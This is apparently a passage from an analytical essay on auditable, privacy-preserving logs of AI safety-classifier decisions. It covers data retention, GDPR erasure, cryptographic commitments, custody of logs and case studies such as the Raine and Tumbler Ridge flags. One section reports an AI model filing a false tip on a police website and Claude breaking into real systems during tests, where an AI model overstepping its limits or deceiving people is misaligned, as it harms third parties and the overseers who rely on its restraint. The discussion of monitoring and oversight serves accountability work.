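1. Claude handles a request, and the usual real-time classifiers score it.
2. The system writes an encrypted safety record to the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's keys, and deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning.
3. Anthropic's software scans the stored records for patterns across requests. Metz describes occasional 15-minute scans.
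4. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team.
5. Anthropic also gets an alert, but cannot open the conversations behind it.

A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). It lists details such as the category of harm, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

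Accounts differ on what the security team can read. Abdullahi writes that the team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the safety data is stored in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both could be right if the team uses the IDs to find the conversations in its company's ordinary records. A company without such records would have little information for investigating an alert.

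Willing's headline also overstates how far Anthropic retreated. Metz reports that customers using the system with Mythos and Fable models must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but now in their own cloud accounts.

The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's login, the bank wants to catch the thief, and its staff can recognise unusual activity better than Anthropic can. The arrangement works less well if the customer's management is responsible for the misuse, because the people who receive the Safety Case have a reason to dismiss it. Anthropic would know that an alert existed but would need the customer's cooperation to learn what triggered it.

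Both systems let at least some of the AI company's software read the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to decrypt the data to scan it, even if no employee can see it. When that comparison appeared, before the beta, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates Anthropic's safeguards, so the customer has to trust a second company, but the data stays within that provider's environment.

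### A signed log of staff access

When Anthropic holds conversations under the ordinary 30-day rule, its staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic states that a "tamper-proof log" records every access and that reviewers cannot suppress or modify it. This statement does not cover the administrators who run the log.

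Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that notifies eligible organisations when an Anthropic employee views their content. Each event gives the time, department, reason code and message ID, but not the employee's name. A version from June described only this feed. Anthropic has since added, in beta, an append-only, signed log for each organisation, with inclusion and consistency proofs that customers can check on their own computers.

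This is the same kind of log proposed for classifier decisions, but it is already in use for a different purpose. The inclusion proofs do not cover every field in the feed. For example, they omit one of the two identifiers for the customer's workspace.

An event may take two business days to reach the customer, and the proofs cannot be used to detect a view that never produced an event. Anthropic has set up its internal tools to record each view, but the customer has to trust that no employee bypassed them. Planted requests can expose gaps in a decision log, but they are of little help here. If a customer sent a message likely to be reviewed and no event followed, the customer could not tell whether the log had missed a view or nobody had looked.

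Few outsiders can use even these checks, and a regulator would need a customer's help to do so. Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible, and the feature excludes consumer plans, Claude Enterprise seats and the services that Amazon and Google operate.

The log also omits safety classifier runs, which generate no access events. Its closest record of an automated safety decision is a preservation event, which Anthropic writes when it keeps content beyond the normal period for use in an investigation or a child safety report. A human reviewer or an automated system can trigger this event, which identifies the message and the reason for keeping it but has no field for a score or threshold.

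### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can suspend these deletion periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought related cases. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get round paywalls might delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased.

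The order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with ordinary API traffic. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI said it never had. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

The parties later agreed to end the general duty from 26 September, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October. The duty had prevented OpenAI from honouring its 30-day deletion promise to most users for more than four months. OpenAI could now resume normal deletions, but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue saving data from accounts that the publishers had flagged. In November the magistrate judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

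An investigator could seek a similar order for classifier records, but only for those that still exist. Zero data retention protected customers in the Times case because there was nothing to preserve. It is less clear what happens when the customer holds the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had explained whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on a customer's servers.

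### What each arrangement leaves for a decision log

The periods and systems leave different evidence with different people:

| Arrangement | What the AI company has | What the customer has |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard API terms, unflagged | Full content for up to 30 days | Any copies it makes |
| Anthropic's standard API terms, flagged | Full content for up to two years, scores for up to seven | Any copies it makes |
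| Ordinary zero data retention | No prompts or responses, but possibly a safety signal | Any copies it makes |
| Private Safety Processing | Alert category and severity | Full alert, and content under its control |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | An alert without the conversations | Safety Case, and encrypted content for 30 days |

An auditor can re-run a classifier on the full content only until the operator deletes it. If someone audits an API service every three months and the operator keeps unflagged content for 30 days, about two thirds of the unflagged content from those three months will be gone by the time of the audit. A log kept for the six months that the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems would last about five months longer than the content.

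Scores kept without the conversations can still help auditors find patterns, such as a sudden fall in high scores after a classifier update, but auditors cannot use them to check whether the classifier scored a particular conversation correctly. A record of only the category and severity, such as "Cyber, high", is less useful still. An auditor cannot check it against a threshold or tell whether the alert came from one alarming request or fifty mild ones.

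An operator could keep a useful decision record even under zero data retention. It could log the score, threshold and classifier version with a cryptographic commitment to the prompt and response, and give the customer the random number needed to check the commitment. In a dispute, the customer could produce the conversation and an auditor could confirm that it matched. The contract would have to allow this. Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata and safety signals. If it does, the operator might not be allowed to keep even the score.

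The customer would also have to keep its copy. A company disputing a false alarm has good reason to do so, but one that used the model for an attack would probably want to delete it. If it did, the operator's log would still record that the conversation existed and what score it received, but nobody could rerun the classifier on the text.

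## How personal data can be deleted without breaking the log

An operator that deletes a conversation on schedule still has the log entry about it, and that entry can be personal data too. The GDPR allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and requires it to delete the data once that purpose has ended. In many cases people can demand erasure sooner. These duties conflict with a log built to expose missing entries. If an operator removes a record from a hash chain to comply, the next check fails, just as it would if an engineer had removed the record to hide a mistake.

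A decision record can be sensitive even without the prompt. The risk categories that Kamimura suggests include encouragement of self-harm and terrorism-related material, and a record's label may be wrong. A refusal in the self-harm category, if linked to a user, may reveal something about that person's health, and the GDPR protects health data more strictly than most personal data.

A company can refuse a request under the right to erasure if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. An image service that suspended a user for digitally undressing a colleague in pictures could therefore often keep the evidence, even if the user asked for its deletion. The colleague also has rights over the pictures, and she might want them erased even though they are the best evidence of what the user did.

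### Guessing a prompt from its hash

Anyone with a copy of a log in Kamimura's format can hash likely prompts and look for matches among the recorded prompt hashes. A good graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so it can hash a list of ten million candidates in less than a hundredth of a second. The attacker only has to hash the list once to check it against every record in the log.

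Many prompts are short, and some follow a pattern, which makes them easier to guess from their hashes. A manager could hash "write a resignation letter for" followed by each name on the staff list and look for matches in the log. User identities can be even easier to guess. If the service hashes ten-digit phone numbers, an attacker can try all ten billion in ten seconds.

Kamimura acknowledges the attack and suggests access controls, rate limits and limited retention. The first two slow down someone who has to query the log, but do not help against someone who already has a copy. Beshane, whose prototype also stores hashes in place of prompts, warns that hashing does not keep a field secret if the field has few possible values. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, similarly considers hashes without a salt or secret key generally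 too weak for personal data on a public blockchain (*Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, 2026).

### Salted commitments and separate storage

As with a secret threshold, the operator can pick a long random number, called a salt, for each record and hash it together with the content:

commitment = H(salt || content)

Only the commitment goes into the log. The operator keeps the salt and the content in a separate store and can later reveal both to an auditor. An attacker who has only the log must guess the salt as well as the prompt. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all for a single guessed prompt would take about 10²² years at a billion hashes a second.

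All salts should have the same length. Otherwise an operator could later claim that the last few characters of the salt were really the first few of the prompt, and the hash would still match.

When the content's retention period ends, the operator destroys the content and the salt. The log still passes every check, because the commitment has not changed. An auditor can still read the score, threshold and decision, and match the ATTEMPT with its outcome. But without the salt, nobody can show which picture the record was about, not even a user who kept a copy, so nobody can check the score by re-running the classifier.

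The operator could send each user the salt along with the answer. This would also help auditors who plant test requests, because they need the salt to find a salted commitment in a downloaded log. But a salt on a user's device survives the operator's deletion, so anyone who obtains it can test guesses against that record.

The EDPB recommends keeping content outside the chain in this way, but notes that the separate store is subject to the GDPR and has its own risks. Deletion also has to cover the store's backups and any copies auditors have taken.

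### Keys that the operator can destroy

Deleting every copy of a record is difficult when an outside log, a backup service and a regulator each have one. The operator can instead encrypt the sensitive fields before sharing the record, and later destroy the key. This method, called crypto-shredding, makes those fields unreadable in all the copies at once. The copies' hashes and signatures stay valid because the encrypted text does not change.

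With one key per user, the operator can erase everything about a person by deleting one 32-byte key. With one key per request, different requests can expire at different times, but the keys take up 1.6 gigabytes a day for 50 million requests. Computing all the keys from one master key would save that space, but deleting a single key would then erase nothing, since the operator could compute it again.

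The fields an operator encrypts determine what an auditor can check after the keys are destroyed. If the operator encrypted the whole record, the auditor can confirm only that a record existed at that position in the log. If it encrypted just the user's identity and the written reason for the refusal, the auditor can still read the score and the decision. Kamimura recommends support for crypto-shredding but doesn't specify which fields to encrypt. If an operator left the required prompt hash unencrypted, someone could still guess the prompt and check the guess against the hash, even after every key was destroyed.

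The EDPB is wary of relying on encryption. Encrypted personal data are still personal data, the key may have leaked before it was deleted, and even the best current encryption will become breakable if the encrypted text is kept forever. Outsiders also have to trust the operator's claim that no copy of the key survives.

### Pruning old records

The decision records themselves must eventually be deleted. The EDPB does not accept that data may be kept for the lifetime of a chain merely because nobody can remove them without detection. Kamimura lists limited retention as a defence against guessing, but the draft's retention periods, from six months to five years, are all minimums.

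An operator can prune a Merkle tree by deleting a record and keeping its hash. In the eight-record tree from earlier, it could delete record 3 and keep L3, and the proofs for the other seven records would still work. It could also delete records 1 to 4 together with every hash below H1234. It could still prove that record 5 is in the log, using L6, H78 and H1234, and that the log has only grown since it had six records. But an auditor whose last saved tree head covered three records could not check that the log has only grown since then, because that consistency proof needs L3 and L4. The operator should wait to delete these hashes until its auditors and witnesses have all saved a head that covers at least the first four records.

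A hash chain needs a small change before an operator can prune it. With hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || recordᵢ), nobody can recompute hᵢ once record i is gone. If the software hashes each record first, the formula becomes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || H(recordᵢ))

The operator can then delete the record and keep its 32-byte hash, and the checking program can continue past the gap. In both structures, the operator also has to delete the salt it added to the record, or an attacker could reconstruct a short record by guessing its fields.

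An operator can combine these methods, deleting the content first and the record later:

| | While the content exists | After deletion of content and salt | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store | Prompt, picture, salt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Log | Decision record | Decision record | Hash of the record |
| What an auditor can check | Whether the classifier gives the recorded score | Whether the decision fits the recorded score and threshold | That a record occupied this place |

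After pruning, auditors can no longer check that every ATTEMPT had an outcome, so they have to do this beforehand. A customer who kept the full record and its inclusion proof can still prove what the record contained.

A dishonest operator could use privacy as an excuse to delete embarrassing records. Deleting whole days of records at a fixed age leaves it less room to do so. When it erases data at a person's request, it can add an entry giving the record's position, the date and the legal ground, but not the person's name. If it erases only the content at first, an auditor can still see the scores and would notice if most erasures involved pictures that were released despite scoring above the threshold.

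### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

Data are personal under the GDPR if they relate to someone who can be identified by means that a person is reasonably likely to use. In its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB treats a salted hash as personal data. Once the salt is deleted, it expects that nobody will be able to link the hash to the original data, provided that the hash function remains unbroken and the salt never leaked. The EDPB (2025) was less guarded in a plain-language summary of its earlier draft, saying that once the separate data are gone, the proof alone cannot identify anyone.

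The EDPB is more confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which it calls useless once the data and the random value are gone. H(salt || content) does not quite qualify, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt. A Pedersen commitment does:

C = gᵐ × hʳ

Here m is a number computed from the content, r is random, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. For every possible m, some r gives the same C, so C alone reveals nothing about m. But the same property means that an operator with a large enough quantum computer could find another pair of m and r that gives C, and then claim that it had logged different content. For a log meant to restrain the operator, a salted hash may therefore be the better choice, even though the EDPB's wording favours this kind of commitment.

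The EDPB's blockchain guidelines apply to an AI company's log mostly by analogy, because they partly exclude chains that a single organisation generates and controls. The EDPB suggests that the same protective measures could still be useful there. It warns that a blockchain designed without deletion in mind may have to be deleted entirely. Blockchain for Europe, a trade association, called this technically unfeasible and legally disproportionate in its comments on the draft, but the EDPB kept the warning. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports very few changes in the final text. An AI company could easily delete its whole log, but doing so would destroy the evidence about millions of other requests.

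The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on pseudonymised data in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and gave some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify those people when it collected the comments.

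The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions. The EDPB applies the ruling to the GDPR in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). On that reading, the same commitment can have a different status depending on who has it:

- For an operator that has the salt or can link the record to an account, it is personal data.
- For a cloud company that stores the log on the operator's instructions, it is personal data too, because the operator's viewpoint counts.
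- For a regulator with a legal right to demand the account details, it is probably personal data, since the EDPB treats legal access as a means reasonably likely to be used.
- For an independent witness that receives only tree heads, it is very unlikely to be personal data.

An auditor's contractual promise not to identify users would help but would not be enough, because the EDPB does not treat a contract as equal to a legal ban. The operator would also have to tell users that it shares records with the auditor, even if the auditor could not identify them. The EDPB also says that anonymous data can become personal again as technology improves. The draft guidelines were open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

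The EU may write part of the ruling into the GDPR. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position on a package of changes (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position keeps the definition of personal data and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, drawing on the privacy group noyb, instead describes a narrower definition that would regularly leave user IDs and IP addresses outside the law. The new article could have that effect for some recipients, but an AI company that can match a user ID to an account would still have personal data. The European Parliament had not adopted its own position by late November, so negotiations had not begun.

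A pending case about church records is similar to erasing someone from a log. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) summarises an opinion of 1 October by Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. Medina concluded that he may seek erasure unless the Church can show compelling grounds that override his rights. If he succeeds, the Church must obscure the identifying details but may keep the date and place of the baptism if they no longer identify him. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the court agrees, a log operator would have a good argument for keeping the time and decision of an erased record, as long as they don't identify the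 user.

### What times, sessions and pseudonyms reveal

That condition is hard to meet. Kamimura warns that timestamps reveal patterns of activity and that session IDs link requests together. In the EDPB's example, an app developer removes the names from its users' daily location tracks, but each track still reveals where the user lives and works.

If an operator published a full log in Kamimura's format, a single public picture could expose a user's other requests. A GENERATE entry can include a plain hash of the picture, so anyone who sees the picture on X could download it, hash it and find the entry. They could then follow that entry to the linked ATTEMPT, which can include a hash of the user's identity. Every other record with the same identity hash belongs to the same user, including requests that Grok refused in private. The search fails if X compresses the picture again, because the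 file then has a different hash.

Posting times may be enough to identify a person. At Grok's peak, about 57 pictures appeared in any ten-second window, so knowing the time of one post leaves at most about 57 candidates. Suppose each candidate posts ten pictures a day at random times. If the observer knows when the same person made a second post, the chance that any other candidate also posted in that ten-second window is about 6%. With a third post, the chance that any other candidate matches all three times is below 0.01%.

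Rounding the timestamps to the nearest hour would make this much harder, but the operator would also have to change the event IDs, which in Kamimura's recommended format contain the time to the millisecond. The operator could also compute each user's pseudonym with a secret key, replace the key every week and destroy the old one. An observer could then link a user's requests only within the same week, but an auditor could no longer trace an attack spread over a month.

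Operators can avoid most of these leaks by giving the records only to authorised auditors and publishing only a hash for each batch. Beshane's signed batches show the top hash, the number of records, the times of the first and last decisions, and the policy. With millions of users, this reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But in a separate log for a small business customer, a batch with one record at three in the morning shows that somebody was working. Withholding the records also stops the public from searching for missing ones, and users have to ask the operator for inclusion proofs.

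Published counts, such as the number of refusals in each category, can also expose individuals. The EDPB describes a company that pays its six engineers €550,000 in total. An internal report gives the total salary of a team that includes five of them as €480,000, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Safety reports could expose people in the same way. Suppose an employer learns that the classifier flagged three self-harm requests across the whole office and two outside the finance department. If only one person works in finance, the employer knows who sent the third request. The operator can withhold small counts and avoid overlapping breakdowns, but then outsiders can't add up the published figures to check that every ATTEMPT had an outcome, so an auditor needs to see the exact numbers in confidence.

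## Who would hold the log and who could inspect it

An auditor can see those exact numbers only if the log's holder cooperates or a law compels disclosure. Hashes and witnesses don't help an auditor get access, since an operator can keep a flawless log and refuse to show it to anyone.

### Five custody arrangements

An operator can hold its log alone or have outside witnesses countersign its tree heads. It can also send the records to an independent log service, its customers, a regulator or an escrow agent. An escrow agent is a neutral party that stores something and releases it only under agreed conditions. Some firms use one to hold software source code.

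| Holder | Who can read the records | Who could alter or withhold them | Who pays | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | The operator, and anyone it or a court lets in | The operator can do both, and nobody could detect an edit | Operator | The operator needs no accomplice |
| Operator with outside witnesses | The same people; witnesses receive only tree heads | The operator can withhold records, but can't change witnessed ones undetected | Operator; public witnesses are free for now | The operator and enough witnesses to sign two versions |
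| Independent log service | The service and the operator, unless the operator sends only hashes | The service can withhold records or keep two versions | Operator, through fees | The operator and the service |
| Customer | The customer, for its own requests | The customer can delete or withhold its copies, but can't forge the operator's signature | Customer, for storage | The operator and the customer |
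| Regulator or escrow agent | The regulator; an agent's clients once the release conditions are met | The holder can lose or withhold records | Taxpayers, a levy on operators, or fees | The operator and the holder |

None of these arrangements stops an operator from leaving a decision out of the log. They differ in what the operator can do to a record after writing it.

Adding witnesses is the easiest way to improve on simply trusting the operator, but witnesses keep no copies of the records, so they can't supply one that the operator says it has lost.

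An independent log service that stores full records would still have a copy. But there are few large AI companies, and a service that depends on two or three of them for its income has a reason to overlook a late batch. Company auditors have the same conflict of interest. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the log service and paying for it with a levy on operators.

Customer custody suits a business that wants evidence against its supplier, but not a case where the customer is the one misusing the model.

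A regulator has the power to investigate, but a full copy of everyone's flagged requests would also be a surveillance tool, and authorities in each country where a global service has users might want their own copy. An escrow agent could store the records encrypted and split the key into three shares, one each for the agent, the regulator and the operator, with any two needed to open a record. The regulator could then open a record with the agent's help even if the operator objected, but could not browse the log by itself.

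An operator could also combine these arrangements, using outside witnesses for most of its log and sending an escrow agent only the entries about human reviews, escalations and threshold changes. At 500 bytes each, 100,000 such entries a day would take up 50 megabytes. Storage is therefore a minor cost in any of these arrangements, and most of the money would go to paying people to inspect the records.

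### The Singapore Consensus on who does what

An international group has tried to divide up the logging work for AI agents. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its companion report on agents includes "auditability" among ten principles, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. The duties are:

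- The agent's developer builds the logging, which should capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The developer also builds an interface where users can check what the agent did for them.
- The deployer adapts the logging to its own use of the agent. It is responsible for tamper evidence and log protection, and for monitoring the records and raising alerts.
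- When several agents work together across companies, whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, keeps their audit trails coherent.

This division makes sense for a bank that uses an agent built by another firm. The bank might need evidence against its supplier, so it has a reason to protect the log. With ChatGPT or Grok, the developer and the deployer are the same company, which would be protecting evidence that could be used against it. The report gives outside evaluators a role in testing agents, but it assigns no logging duties to outsiders.

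Bengio and colleagues also say regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident audit trails, and cite Article 12 of the EU AI Act as the most explicit rule. The consensus they describe goes further on tamper evidence than Article 12 does.

### How outsiders have learned of safety flags

Nobody outside the companies has had routine access to such records. In the two best-known cases, the public learned about safety flags from a bereaved family's lawsuit and from a newspaper.

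Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and they sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet according to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. His last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm.

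Fortune (2025) reported the figure of 377 the day after the family sued. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death.

The origin of the scores is less clear than the complaint suggests. The family presents them as data that OpenAI's systems generated in real time. But the family already had the count of 377 when it first sued, probably before it could have forced OpenAI to hand over internal records. OpenAI offers a moderation classifier to the public, so the family's lawyers may have run the saved conversations through that tool. The scores would then show how the public classifier scored the messages afterwards, which could differ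 from what OpenAI's live systems recorded while Adam was alive.

A tamper-evident log with full decision records would have settled this. Each entry would give the time, the classifier version and the threshold. The threshold matters because 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less, and an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI treated a flag at that level as a reason to act. The escalation entries, or their absence, would be the most useful because they would show whether any of the flags reached a human reviewer. The log would also have preserved the 0% score as evidence that the classifier missed the image, though it would not have corrected the score. It could not show whether the conversations caused his death.

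The second case began in June 2025, when OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account without telling the police, the company confirmed to Bloomberg (*OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, most of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Wall Street Journal made the flag public 11 days later, according to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised that the company had not alerted the police, DW reports.

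The victims' lawsuits contain a more detailed account, which no court has tested yet. The plaintiffs allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders overruled it. They attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat.

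OpenAI has admitted the flag and the ban, so proof that nobody had altered those two records would add little. A log of human decisions could help more with the disputed part. If whoever rejected the recommendation had to sign an entry giving the reason and the policy that applied, the court could see who decided and whether the company followed its own threshold. Janssen lists a related question, whether someone's authority was valid when they used it. Answering that would require the log to also record who had authority over referrals in June 2025. The log would still miss an instruction given by phone.

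The log could also show how many other accounts the safety team recommended for referral that month, and how many of those recommendations the company accepted. Outsiders know about this one account because an attack followed, but they don't have those numbers. Without them it is hard to judge whether the refusal was an exception or normal practice.

The attacker later used a second account, and *Mother Jones* published parts of her conversations about firearms. Decision records would show how OpenAI's classifiers scored those later chats. But a log could have led to a police warning only if someone with the power to call the police had read the entries before February.

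The conversations took almost ten months to become public. OpenAI gave them to the Canadian police after the attack, and British Columbia demanded them in its own lawsuit. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to make the chats public with narrow redactions, such as for advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed release by citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act. The judge rejected these arguments because neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT.

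Canada has explored giving outsiders earlier access. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, the country's AI minister met Altman in late February, and they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. Outside experts would then make the decision that went wrong in the Tumbler Ridge case. But they would see only what OpenAI flagged and sent them, unless they could also check a log for cases the company had held back.

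### Records that nobody read

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

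Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action and calls the real-world impact of all the cases minimal.

Anthropic evidently kept a record of the tip, since it could quote the tip word for word. The police also received the tip, but their system marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. A hash chain could have kept both copies intact for 72 days without anyone noticing either one.

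In a similar but more serious case, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, because the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

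The January case is a good argument for outside inspection, because it came to light only when the company had to prepare its records for someone else. The search covered 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read, so Anthropic used a model to check the behaviour of its own models. An outside inspector might prefer a model from another company, in case Claude tends to overlook certain things in other copies of Claude.

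For the police form, the remedy would have been an alert whenever a model submitted anything to a government website, with a person assigned to read it within a day. A tamper-evident log could support this by recording when each search ran, which records it covered and what it found. The Philadelphia police had only Anthropic's word that it discovered the tip on 28 September. With a witnessed entry from that day, they could have confirmed that Anthropic knew by then, but they could not have ruled out that someone had read the transcript earlier without making an entry.

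### An inspection, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to know how an operator handles threats of violence. In this invented example, the operator's classifiers have made nine billion decisions over three months, and its reviewers have examined 2,400 possible threats and referred 60 of them to the police.

1. **Request.** The inspector states the period, the question and the kinds of record needed, and orders the operator to stop deleting the related conversations.
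2. **Sample.** The inspector obtains a tree head that witnesses have already signed for the period, and only then picks records at random. If the operator knew the choice earlier, it could tidy those records before the witnesses signed.
3. **Inclusion proofs.** The operator supplies each chosen record with its proof, and a consistency proof between the tree heads from the start and end of the period.
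4. **Controlled access to content.** The inspector reads the conversations on a locked machine that cannot copy them, and checks that each one matches the commitment in its record. The machine logs every conversation the inspector opens.
5. **Report.** The inspector publishes error rates, missing records and the tree head used, but no conversations. The operator gets the individual cases in confidence and a chance to answer.

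The order to stop deletion comes first because the content may be deleted within days. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends collecting the most short-lived evidence within reach first. If the customer holds the conversations, the inspector needs a second order addressed to the customer.

If the inspector picked 300 of the nine billion records at random, the chance of including even one of the 2,400 reviewed threats would be about 1 in 12,500, so the operator should keep human reviews in a separate, numbered log. At 20 minutes a case, one inspector would need about 20 working weeks to read the 2,340 threats that the operator did not refer, or two and a half weeks to read a random 300. As with planted requests, 300 would very probably be enough to reveal an error rate of 1%.

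Threats that the classifier never flagged are harder to find. An inspector who reads 300 unflagged conversations and finds no threats can conclude only that threats probably make up less than 1% of such conversations, and 1% of nine billion is 90 million. Sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold is more productive, as is looking up the accounts of people who later committed violence.

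Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain how much an investigation's findings depend on access. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and three parties investigate. The company that made the model can examine its weights and training data. The financial firm has the logs and prompts. The regulator sees only inputs and outputs, so it has to infer the cause by probing the system from outside, and it reaches the least certain conclusion. They also note that AI companies have no standard way yet to disclose evidence to such an investigator. The procedure above would give the regulator roughly the same access as the financial firm. That is enough to check decisions against policy, though perhaps not to explain why a classifier scored a threat at 0.1.

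The inspection also requires an operator that has to comply. European authorities will have a right to see the logs of high-risk systems, but a general chatbot is not classed as high-risk, so inspecting its logs would currently require the operator's consent, a court order or a new law.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The European Union already runs a public database of automated and human moderation decisions. Its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires a platform to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts the user's content. The platform must also send the statement, without personal data, to the European Commission, which opened the database in September 2023. Each entry includes the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, and whether the platform used automation.

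The EU's Digital Services Act database shows that a regulator can collect such records in bulk. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (2023), analysed 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. Because the Commission holds its own copy, a platform can't secretly change an entry afterwards.

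Trujillo and colleagues compared the database's entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, which did not always suit what they had to report. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million entries from November 2023 and concluded that the format leaves platforms a great deal of discretion over what they disclose. These studies cover the database's first months, and the Commission has since revised the format.

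An AI decision log with optional fields and free-form labels would probably have the same problem, even if the operator signed and chained it properly. The log would need compulsory, standardised fields and inspectors who compare a sample of entries with the underlying content. The public database doesn't allow that comparison by itself because it omits the posts.

It also omits decisions to leave a post up, because platforms must give a statement of reasons only when they restrict something. A researcher can count the posts X removed but not the ones its systems examined and allowed. An AI log that recorded only restrictions would have contained nothing about the images that Grok released.

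### Whether discoverable records discourage flagging

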